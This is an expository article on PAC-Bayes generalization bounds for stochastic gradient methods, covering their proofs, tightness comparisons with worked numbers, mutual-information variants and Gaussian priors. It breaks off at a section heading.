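# PAC-Bayes generalization bounds and their limits for stochastic gradient methods

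## What is a PAC-Bayes bound meant to tell us?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on a learned predictor's average error on new data. The limit depends on the error on the training data and on a measure of how far training moved the choice of predictor from a distribution fixed beforehand. The theory dates from the late 1990s and attracted new interest after *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used it to obtain meaningful guarantees for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. Researchers still dispute whether such guarantees explain why the networks learn or only confirm that they did.

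### Risk and the generalization gap

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, introduce the subject with a set of medical records. Each record holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. A learning algorithm takes the records and returns a predictor, which maps markers to a diagnosis. A loss function scores each diagnosis, here 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

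The *empirical risk* is the average loss on the n training records. The *population risk* is the average loss on new data from the same source. We can't compute it because we don't have the whole source distribution. The *generalization gap* is the population risk minus the empirical risk. If a rule misdiagnoses 2% of the patients in the training sample and 7% of new patients, the gap is 5 percentage points.

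A poor predictor can have a small gap. A rule that ignores the markers and always predicts "healthy" will do about as badly on new patients as on old ones, so its gap is close to zero. *Excess risk* measures quality as the population risk of the learned predictor minus the lowest population risk in the class of predictors under consideration. If the best rule in the class errs on 4% of new patients, the rule with 7% error has an excess risk of 3 percentage points.

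The guarantee assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. It therefore doesn't cover a rule learned from patients at sea level and then used in a high-altitude city, where blood oxygen is lower.

Even under that assumption a sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, so most bounds come with a *confidence level*, 1 − δ. Shawe-Taylor (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning*, describes δ as "the probability of being misled by the training set". With δ = 0.01, the bound holds for at least 99% of the samples that the source could have produced. (A related family of results limits the average gap over all samples and has no δ in it.)

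A bound is *vacuous* if it is at least as large as the maximum value of the loss. For example, an upper limit of 1.3 on an error rate is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A limit of 0.6 on a balanced yes-or-no problem is not vacuous, even though random guessing has an expected error rate of 0.5.

Theorists also care about how fast a bound shrinks as the sample size n grows. Halving the bound takes four times as much data if it shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but only twice as much if it shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

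### How gradient methods choose a predictor

A neural network's predictions depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, computes the direction in which the training loss rises fastest (the gradient), moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. In *full-batch* training, every step averages the gradient over all n examples. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small batch of them, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

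*One-pass* SGD uses each example only once, so every step uses fresh data and its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the population risk. *Multi-pass* SGD goes through the same sample many times. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the examples used to compute the next gradient, and training can begin to fit patterns that exist only in the sample. Full-batch gradient descent reuses its data in the same way from the second step.

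### Why a bound for one predictor is not enough

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts with a case where a guarantee is easy to get, a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor's population risk exceeds its empirical risk on n examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, that margin is 4.8 percentage points.

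Training breaks the condition because it uses the data to pick the predictor. Suppose 1,000 predictors answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If training then selects a perfect scorer, that predictor has an empirical risk of 0 but a population risk of one half. The 99% guarantee for ten examples allows a gap of only 0.48, so it fails for the selected predictor. The guarantee holds with high probability for each predictor separately, but the probability that it holds for all 1,000 at once is much lower.

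The classical fix is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all M candidates, so ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula. With 1,000 examples, selecting from a million predictors only doubles the margin, from 4.8 points to 9.6. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million different settings. With 60,000 training examples, the formula then gives a margin of about 13.6, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

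More refined measures of a class's size have the same problem. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way, and it is finite for many infinite classes. For neural networks, however, it is typically at least the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy point out that bounds of this type are already vacuous for a fully connected network with 72 units in its first layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of those units has 784 weights, one per pixel, so the first layer alone has about as many weights as there are training images.

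Dziugaite and Roy were responding to experiments by Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals, who trained large networks with SGD on standard image datasets and reached almost zero training error with low test error. When they replaced the labels with random ones, SGD still reached almost zero training error. With ten equally common classes and random labels, every predictor has a population risk of 90%, so the gap is about 0.9. A bound that depends only on the network's architecture and the sample size must also hold for random labels, so it cannot be small for the real ones. Tighter arithmetic cannot fix this, so a useful bound must depend on the data or on what the algorithm did with them.

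### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

The union bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the candidates, but the shares can also be unequal. If predictor f receives a share P(f), fixed in advance, then ln(1/P(f)) replaces ln M in its guarantee. Predictors with large shares get tighter guarantees and the rest get looser ones, since the shares must sum to 1. This still fails for continuous weights, where any single setting normally has probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by giving guarantees for distributions over predictors.

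The *prior*, P, is a distribution over predictors that does not depend on the sample used in the bound. The *posterior*, Q, is any distribution over predictors chosen after seeing the sample. For a network, Q might be a distribution over weights centred on the trained weights. The guarantee applies to a *randomized predictor*, where the user draws a new predictor from Q for each case and uses its prediction. The theorem bounds the average risk over these draws, so the risk of an individual draw may exceed the bound.

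The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses belief or a modelling assumption, and Bayes' rule turns it into one particular posterior. A PAC-Bayes bound requires neither the belief nor Bayes' rule. It holds for every prior fixed without the sample and for every posterior, however the user arrived at it. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) treats the prior as a parameter of the bound, often chosen because it is easy to calculate with. A prior that suits the problem badly makes the bound large but not false.

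The distance between the two distributions is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q. Its unit, when the logarithm is natural, is the nat. Take just two predictors, A and B, with prior probabilities p and 1 − p and posterior probabilities q and 1 − q. Then

KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Prior on A, B | Posterior on A, B | KL(Q‖P), nats |
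|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.82 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | infinite |

The divergence is zero when the posterior equals the prior, and large when the posterior shifts weight onto a predictor to which the prior gave very little. It is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the second row gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

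The standard PAC-Bayes bound can be infinite even for a simple algorithm. Frey and colleagues consider one that estimates the mean of a normal distribution by averaging its sample. Its posterior is a single point, which could lie anywhere on a continuous line, and no prior can give positive probability to every such point. The bound is therefore infinite whatever the prior. Ordinary training also ends in a single setting of the weights, so applying the theory to it requires an additional technique.

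### A bound in words, and where it came from

*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) proves one version for losses between 0 and 1. The prior is fixed before a sample of n examples is drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once, the posterior's average population risk is at most its average empirical risk plus a square-root term. Inside the square root is the KL divergence plus small terms that grow only logarithmically with n and 1/δ, all divided by about 2n.

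Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the posterior may depend on the data. With 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, a divergence of 100 nats adds about 3 percentage points to the training error, and 5,000 nats adds about 20. At 120,000 nats, the bound is vacuous.

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example using a different standard bound. On a sample of 500 examples, one predictor makes no mistakes and another is wrong half the time. The prior gives them equal weight, so a predictor drawn from it errs on a quarter of the sample on average. The bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, that a posterior with almost all its weight on the first predictor has a population risk of at most 6.2%. If that predictor had been chosen before seeing any data, the simple bound for a fixed predictor would have given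 5.5%, so letting the data choose between the two raises the bound by less than one percentage point.

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) first combined such guarantees with Bayesian methods in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. According to Shawe-Taylor's *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the 1997 bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of predictors consistent with the training data, and it still depended on the number of dimensions.

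In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1998) then gave the bound for a countable list of predictors with unequal shares of the failure probability, along with a first theorem for randomized predictors. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) explained that he wanted a prior to carry information about the expected setting, as Bayesians do, while keeping a guarantee that holds for any source distribution. He also offered the theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension.

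### Certifying and explaining

Someone who has trained one model may just want a trustworthy bound on its error. Such a bound, computed for one trained predictor from available data, is called a *certificate*. A held-out test set is a strong alternative. If the user sets some data aside and looks at them only after training, the predictor does not depend on those data, so the elementary bound applies again.

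Holding out a test set leaves less data for training; Picard-Weibel and colleagues put the usual share for testing at 10 to 35 percent. A subtler problem, which Frey and colleagues note, is that anyone who adjusts the algorithm in response to test results strictly needs a new test set. A PAC-Bayes certificate can in principle use every example for both training and the guarantee. Its value depends on whether the bound is as low as one from a test set would be.

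A good certificate may do little to explain why an algorithm learns. Alquier imagines a certificate that the risk is at most 0.12 with 99% probability. This doesn't show whether a larger sample would lower the figure or whether 0.12 is the best that the class allows. Answering that requires a bound on the excess risk with a known rate in the sample size n, and such a bound usually involves quantities that can't be computed from data.

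Picard-Weibel and colleagues criticise the certificates for deep networks, many of which use part of the data to build the prior. They argue that if this prior already favours predictors that do well on the remaining data, PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". The certificate is valid, but it does not explain why training on the first part of the data produced good predictors.

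Suppose training finds a predictor that fits the sample at least as well as the best predictor in the class. Then its average excess risk is no larger than its average generalization gap, so a bound on the gap that shrinks at the right rate would explain the algorithm's success. If the true excess risk falls as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, but the bound does not shrink, the bound is correct but does not explain why the algorithm works. Convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum, allow a clean test because theorists know the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee for them.

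## How is a PAC-Bayes bound proved, and which form is tightest?

Almost all PAC-Bayes bounds in use share the same short proof. *Generalization Bounds*, a book-length survey by Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), traces most of the known results to two ingredients: replacing the posterior with the prior inside an average, and limiting how far a sample average strays from its mean. The versions differ in how they measure the gap between population risk and empirical risk. With 60,000 training examples and the same KL divergence, one standard version gives an upper bound of 15.4% on the error, while another gives 23.4%.

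A predictor f has population risk R(f) and empirical risk r(f) on a sample S of n independent examples. R(Q) and r(Q) are the averages of these risks over predictors drawn from the posterior Q. The loss lies between 0 and 1 until the discussion of unbounded losses.

### The proof in three steps

The version Alquier presents, which comes from Olivier Catoni's work, starts by multiplying the gap R(f) − r(f) by a positive number λ that the user fixes before seeing the sample.

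*Change of measure.* The posterior depends on the sample, which makes averages over it hard to analyse. Averages over the prior are easier, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula connects the two. For any function φ that gives each predictor a number,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ],

where E_Q and E_P are averages over predictors drawn from Q and from P. To prove it, reweight the prior by e^φ, so that predictor f receives probability P(f)e^φ(f)/E_P[e^φ]. Call this new distribution P_φ. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

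KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[e^φ].

KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which proves the inequality. Equality holds when Q = P_φ.

Suppose two predictors, A and B, have equal prior probability, and φ is 2 for A and 0 for B. Then ln E_P[e^φ] is 1.434. A posterior with 90% of its weight on A has an average φ of 1.8, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.368 + 1.434 = 1.802. With all the weight on A, the average is 2 and the upper bound is 2.127.

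*Exponential moment.* Now let φ(f) be λ(R(f) − r(f)). The quantity to control is E_P[e^φ], which varies from sample to sample. For any single predictor chosen in advance, r(f) is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about such averages, then limits the mean of e^φ(f) over samples to e^(λ²/(8n)). The limit is the same for every f, so it also holds on average over predictors drawn from the prior:

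E_P E_S[e^(λ(R(f) − r(f)))] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

Because the prior P does not depend on the sample S, we can swap the two expectations, and the same upper bound holds for E_S E_P. This step of the proof requires that independence.

The 1,000 coin-tossing predictors of the previous section show what goes wrong when the prior depends on the sample. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on whichever predictor scores best on the ten questions, and take λ = 10. Hoeffding's limit on the average of e^φ is e^1.25, or about 3.5. But in 62% of samples the best scorer has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of one half, so e^φ is e^5, or about 148, and the average over all samples is above 90.

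*Markov's inequality.* A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, E_P[e^φ] is at most e^(λ²/(8n))/δ. Putting this into the change-of-measure formula and dividing by λ gives the bound:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The bound holds for all posteriors at once because the proof needs a high-probability bound only on E_P[e^φ], which does not depend on Q. When E_P[e^φ] is small, the change of measure gives the result for every Q. A user can therefore try any number of posteriors and keep the one with the lowest bound without weakening the guarantee. The *Gibbs posterior*, which weights each predictor f in proportion to P(f)e^(−λr(f)), gives the lowest bound because it attains equality in the Donsker–Varadhan formula with φ = −λr.

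The union bound is a special case of this bound. If M predictors have equal prior probability and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M. Setting λ to √(8n ln(M/δ)) gives a margin of √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), as before.

In that example the best λ is known in advance. In general it is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on the posterior and therefore on the data, but the theorem requires a λ that does not depend on the data. Alquier describes the usual remedy, which is to prove the bound for a grid of values and split δ among them. With n = 60,000, the powers of e from 1 to n make a grid of 12 values, which adds only ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence. Rounding λ to the grid loosens the bound a little more.

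### Three measures of the gap

Nothing in the argument requires φ to be a multiple of the gap. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, state the general result, which they credit to Rivasplata and colleagues (2020). For any function F of the predictor and the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(E_S E_P[e^F]/δ).

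A good F is large when the two risks are far apart, yet has an exponential moment, E_S E_P[e^F], that stays small.

The bound that John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced in 2001 uses the *binary KL divergence*, which is the previous section's formula for two predictors applied to an empirical risk q and a population risk p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Set F to n·kl(r(f)‖R(f)). To see that its exponential moment is small, consider a predictor with error rate p that makes k mistakes on n examples. The probability of exactly k mistakes contains the factor p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), and e^F contains the same factor in its denominator. Multiplying the two cancels p and leaves the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. That is at most 1, and k takes n + 1 values, so the moment is at most n + 1. Andreas Maurer sharpened this to 2√n in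 2004. A convexity argument extends the limit to losses between 0 and 1, and another moves the average over Q inside the divergence. The result is

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ c, where c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

(The preprint of the survey by Hellström and colleagues has 2n in the denominator, but its proof gives n, which agrees with Alquier.) The guarantee is the largest R(Q) that satisfies this inequality. It has no closed form, but bisection finds it quickly.

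McAllester's square-root bound now follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which turns the binary-KL form into

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

McAllester's 1999 version had slightly larger constants, with ln(1/δ) + (5/2)ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n/δ) and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. He proved it using a "quantifier reversal lemma" instead of the change of measure.

Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, avoided the logarithmic term by computing an exponential moment exactly. If the loss is 0 or 1, one example multiplies e^(−λr(f)) by e^(−λ/n) when f errs and by 1 when it doesn't. The average of e^(−λr(f)) over samples is therefore [1 − R(f)(1 − e^(−λ/n))]^n. Subtract the logarithm of that expression from −λr(f), and the resulting F has an exponential moment of exactly 1. Solving for the risk gives

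R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−(λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

Catoni used an approximation in earlier drafts, then found that the exact expression was simpler and tighter. In his example, a single predictor fixed in advance is wrong on 20% of 1,000 examples. At 99% confidence, his bound on its true error rate is 24.0% with λ = 234, compared with 24.8% from Hoeffding's inequality.

Catoni's bound again has a free parameter λ, which the user must either fix in advance or choose from a grid, which loosens the bound. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) show in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that minimizing Catoni's expression over all λ gives the same number as inverting the binary KL divergence, provided that the logarithmic terms match. The binary-KL bound is thus Catoni's bound with the best λ, and its ln(2√n) term is the penalty for choosing λ after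 seeing the data. With 60,000 examples, this penalty is 6.2 nats.

### Why a perfect training score gives a faster rate

When the posterior makes no training errors, the binary KL divergence reduces to kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p). The bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−c) ≤ c,

and c has n in its denominator with no square root. The same conclusion follows from elementary probability. A predictor with error rate p gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). For this to be a plausible accident, p can't be much larger than 1/n.

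The square-root form is loose when error rates are near zero because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, which is accurate near one half, where the number of mistakes fluctuates most, but poor near zero. For q = 0 and p = 0.05, the binary KL divergence is 0.051, while Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.005.

The faster rate requires the KL divergence to stay roughly constant as the sample grows. If it grows in proportion to n, c does not shrink, whatever the training error. If the KL divergence stays at 5,000 nats, with zero training error and 95% confidence, doubling the sample from 60,000 to 120,000 examples lowers the binary-KL bound from 8.0% to 4.1% and the square-root bound from 20.4% to 14.4%.

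A small but non-zero training error gives an intermediate bound. The binary KL divergence is at least (p − q)²/(2p) whenever p exceeds q, and solving for p gives the explicit bound r(Q) + c + √(2r(Q)c + c²). If the KL divergence stays constant as n grows, the square-root term eventually shrinks as 1/√n, but the factor r(Q) keeps it small when the posterior fits the training data well.

Some problems allow a rate of 1/n for the excess risk even when no predictor is perfect. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes the Bernstein condition that makes this possible. For each predictor, the variance of the difference between its loss and the best predictor's loss on the same example must be at most a constant times the average difference. Predictors that are nearly as good as the best one then nearly always agree with it, so distinguishing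 them from it takes less data. The condition is an assumption about the source distribution, and the training error alone can't confirm it.

### A worked comparison

Take n = 60,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, a training error of 3% and 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The logarithmic term is

ln(2√60,000/0.05) = ln(9,798) = 9.19,

and therefore c = 5,009.19/60,000 = 0.0835.

The square-root form adds √(0.0835/2) = 0.204 to the training error, which gives 23.4%.

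For the binary-KL form, the task is to find the error rate p above 3% at which kl(0.03‖p) reaches 0.0835. At p = 15% the divergence is 0.0798, so 15% is still compatible with the sample. At 16% it is 0.0894, which is too much. The crossing point is 15.39%:

0.03 ln(0.03/0.1539) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.8461) = −0.0491 + 0.1326 = 0.0835.

The guarantee is 15.4%. At the 23.4% that the square-root form allows, the divergence would be 0.168, twice the limit.

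| Form of the bound | Training error 3% | Training error 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Explicit formula, r + c + √(2rc + c²) | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Catoni, λ = n | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Catoni, λ = 1.77n | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Binary KL, inverted numerically | 15.4% | 8.0% |

In Catoni's bound, λ = 1.77n is almost ideal at 3% training error but too small at zero training error, where a larger λ always gives a tighter bound. A poor guess for λ can make the bound very loose. For example, λ = 0.1n gives a bound of 87% at 3% training error. The binary-KL form doesn't require guessing λ.

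Explicit formulas are convenient, but they lose much of the gain in tightness. A common simplification, r + √(2rc) + 2c, given by both Alquier and Maurer et al., yields a bound of 26.8% here, which is looser than the plain square-root form. Even the better formula in the table beats the square-root form only when the resulting bound is below 25%, because (p − q)²/(2p) exceeds 2(p − q)² only when p is below one quarter.

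Lamb and colleagues measured such differences on language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. On average, the square-root forms were about 1.5 percentage points looser than the optimized Catoni bound, while the explicit formula in the table and an equivalent one with a tunable parameter were about 6.9 points looser. One of the four benchmarks had only 792 examples for computing the bound, and samples of that size tend to produce bounds in the range where the explicit formulas are looser.

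In the worked example, removing the entire 9.19-nat logarithmic term would lower the binary-KL bound by less than 0.02 percentage points. The KL divergence matters far more. To guarantee an error of at most 5% with a training error of 3%, the divergence would have to fall from 5,000 nats to about 284 with the binary-KL form, or to about 39 with the square-root form.

### Averaging over samples and the best prior

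A bound on the average gap over all samples is easier to prove. It replaces Markov's inequality with Jensen's inequality, which for the exponential function says that e raised to the average of a quantity is at most the average of e raised to that quantity. The ln(1/δ) term disappears. So does the difficulty with λ, because the average KL divergence is a fixed number that doesn't change from sample to sample. With the best λ,

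E_S[R(Q) − r(Q)] ≤ √(E_S[KL(Q‖P)]/(2n)).

This form raises a question that has a clean answer: which prior makes the right-hand side smallest? Let Q̄ be the average posterior, the distribution of the learned predictor when the sample is also random. For any prior P, the logarithm of Q/P is the logarithm of Q/Q̄ plus the logarithm of Q̄/P. Averaging over predictors and samples gives an identity that Catoni states in his introduction:

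E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P).

The prior P appears only in the last term, which is never negative and is zero when P = Q̄. The average posterior Q̄ is therefore the best prior in expectation.

For example, suppose an algorithm puts 90% of its weight on predictor A for half of all samples and 90% on predictor B for the other half. Its average posterior is 50–50. Using this average as the prior gives an average KL divergence of 0.37 nats. A prior of 80% on A and 20% on B gives 0.59 nats, and the difference of 0.22 is the KL divergence of the 50–50 distribution from the 80–20 prior.

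The average posterior is a valid prior in a theorem because it does not depend on the particular sample, but nobody can use it to compute a certificate because it depends on the unknown source distribution. The next section covers priors meant to approximate it with a Gaussian or with part of the data.

With the best prior, what remains is E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)], which is the *mutual information* I(W;S) between the learned predictor W and the sample S. It measures, in nats, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Substituting it gives the mutual information bound,

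|E[R(W) − r(W)]| ≤ √(I(W;S)/(2n)).

Hellström and colleagues credit this result to Xu and Raginsky (2017), who built on work by Russo and Zou (2016). Russo and Zou studied an analyst who computes many measurements on one dataset and then reports the one that looks most interesting. They bounded the bias in the reported number in terms of how much information the choice carries about the measurements. Xu and Raginsky recognized that learning has the same structure, with predictors in place of measurements, and extended the result to infinite sets of predictors.

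An algorithm that ignores its data has zero mutual information between its output and the sample, and its average gap is zero. An algorithm that chooses among M predictors has at most ln M nats, which gives the same rate as the union bound. The bound shrinks as the sample grows only if the information grows more slowly than n. Applying the same averaging argument to the binary KL divergence gives kl(E[r(W)]‖E[R(W)]) ≤ I(W;S)/n, with no logarithmic term. An algorithm that always fits its sample perfectly therefore has an average population risk of at most I(W;S)/n.

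The bound has the same defect that the previous section described for the average of a normal sample. If the weights are a continuous, deterministic function of continuous data, the mutual information is infinite.

Bu and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by using the information that W carries about each example separately, which is possible because the average gap is a sum of contributions from single examples. When W is the average of n normal observations, this information is ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or roughly 1/(2n), nats per example. The method works only for bounds on the gap averaged over training samples. Hellström and colleagues cite a counterexample by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) in which W is independent of each individual example, yet the gap is large with non-negligible probability. Another remedy is to measure information relative to a larger pool of examples from which the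 training set is randomly chosen, as the supersample bounds in a later section do.

### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error and the logarithmic loss have no maximum. The change of measure and Markov's inequality still apply to them, but Hoeffding's lemma does not, so the proof needs another way to bound the exponential moment.

The mildest substitute is to assume that each predictor's loss is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Hellström and colleagues derive a square-root bound for this case, with a margin of

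√(2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

A loss between 0 and 1 has σ of at most one half, and substituting that value gives almost exactly the earlier formula. The user must know a σ that is valid for every predictor and can't get one from the sample. Wang and Yang weaken the assumption to allow heavier, sub-exponential tails, for which the exponential moment is finite only for small λ. They still obtain fast rates by combining this weaker assumption with the Bernstein condition.

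For heavier tails the exponential moment is infinite and the whole argument fails. Alquier and Guedj (2018) replaced the change-of-measure formula by Hölder's inequality, which needs only ordinary moments. If the variance of each predictor's loss is at most v, one case of their theorem limits the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

√(v/(nδ)) · √(E_P[(Q/P)²]).

Two factors loosen this bound considerably. The first is 1/√δ, which is 10 at 99% confidence, whereas a logarithmic dependence would give √(ln 100), or about 2.1. The second is the square root of the average squared ratio Q/P, which grows much faster than the square root of the KL divergence. For a posterior concentrated on one of a million equally weighted predictors, the two are 1,000 and 3.7. The theorem's advantage is that it does not require independent examples, although the simple factor v/n does.

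### Refinements since 2023

For bounded losses, choosing a better measure of the gap between empirical and true risk can improve the bound only slightly. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand showed that any convex function of the two risks yields a PAC-Bayes bound. According to Alquier, later work suggests that none of these functions improves on the binary KL divergence in expectation by more than the ln(2√n) term. Lamb and colleagues replace that term with ln(2 + √(2n)), which is about a third of a nat smaller with 60,000 examples. Larger improvements require changing another part of the proof.

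*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun, Kuzborskij and Orabona, 2023) changes how the proof treats individual losses. It uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, one example at a time, that a predictor's loss will be lower than a proposed value of its population risk. If the proposed value is correct, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the true risk is lower than proposed, and a gambler who bets the other way can detect a higher risk. In the general theorem, F is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

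The binary-KL proof treats every loss as if it were either 0 or 1. The betting proof uses the losses' actual spread, so its bound can be tighter when losses lie strictly between 0 and 1 and vary little. This bound also holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, and the binary-KL bound can be derived by relaxing it.

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses a betting argument to replace the KL divergence with a new divergence. To see why this can help, suppose the posterior equals the prior except that it moves 1% of its weight onto a predictor with a tiny prior probability, e^(−L). The KL divergence is then about L/100, and after the square root the margin is a tenth of what it would be for the full L. But 1% of the weight can contribute only about 1% of that predictor's gap, so the KL form is roughly ten times too loose. The new divergence gives a tighter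 bound in such cases, and it is never worse than KL beyond logarithmic factors. The improvement depends on the posterior leaving most of its weight where the prior put it, whereas a posterior centred on a trained network's parameters, thousands of nats from its prior, has moved nearly all of it.

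## How do the prior and the posterior set the size of the bound?

The comparison in the previous section assumed a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. For a neural network, the divergence depends on how far the trained weights lie from the prior's centre and on how much random noise the network can tolerate in its weights. In a typical calculation, moving the prior's centre from zero to a point learned from half the data cuts the divergence by a factor of more than 1,000.

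### The divergence between two Gaussians

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use Gaussian distributions over the weights, because their KL divergence has a closed form. Suppose a network has d weights, the prior has mean w₀ and covariance matrix Σ_P, and the posterior has mean w and covariance matrix Σ_Q. The general formula, which Dziugaite and Roy use, is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [tr(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q) − d + (w − w₀)ᵀΣ_P⁻¹(w − w₀) + ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q)].

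If each distribution adds independent noise of equal size to every weight, with standard deviation σ in the prior and s in the posterior, this simplifies to

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)].

The first term comes from moving the centre, and the second comes from changing the noise level. The second term is zero only when s = σ, and because it is multiplied by d, even a modest mismatch makes it large. In a network with a million weights, halving the noise level adds 318,000 nats even if the centre doesn't move. As s approaches zero, the second term grows without limit, which is why the standard bound fails for a single setting of the weights.

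Many bounds therefore use the same noise level in both distributions, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

The divergence does not depend explicitly on the number of weights, so a large network can have a small divergence if training moves its weights only a short distance and the network still works when noise perturbs them.

The user must list candidate values for the prior's σ without using the data, but can choose among them after seeing it. Dziugaite and Roy follow John Langford and Rich Caruana in using a geometric sequence of values and giving the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability δ. Choosing even the hundredth value then adds only 9.7 nats to the bound's ln(1/δ) term. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that mixing all the candidates into a single prior gives much the same result.

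### Noise and flat minima

Doubling σ cuts the divergence to a quarter, but the extra noise usually raises the training error of the randomized predictor. With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and a training error of 3%, a divergence of 5,000 nats gave a bound of 15.4%. If σ doubles and the training error stays at 3%, the divergence falls to 1,250 nats and the bound to 7.9%. Doubling σ lowers the bound as long as the training error stays below about 8.5%.

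A minimum of the training loss is called *flat* if the weights can move some way in most directions without raising the loss much, and *sharp* if they can't. At a flat minimum, σ can be larger without raising the loss much, which gives a smaller bound. Dziugaite and Roy trace the idea to work from the 1990s by Hinton and van Camp and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who put it in terms of description length. Weights at a flat minimum can be written down less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so their description is shorter.

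Noise with σ = 0.01 in each of a million weights displaces the whole weight vector by about σ√d = 10 units. If training moved the weights only 1 unit from their starting point, the network must withstand a random displacement ten times as long. Alquier shows that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the noise can raise the training risk by up to Lσ√d, or 10L here. That guarantee is weak, so in practice one has to add the noise and measure how much the training risk rises.

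The noise can also differ from weight to weight. Langford and Caruana increased it in each weight of a very small network until the training error rose by about one percentage point. Dziugaite and Roy found this unsuitable for large networks, where most individual weights have almost no effect on their own, so they used SGD to adjust all the means and variances together to minimize the bound. (Researchers also use noise as a device for analysing ordinary SGD, which returns a single setting of the weights.)

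### Where to centre the prior

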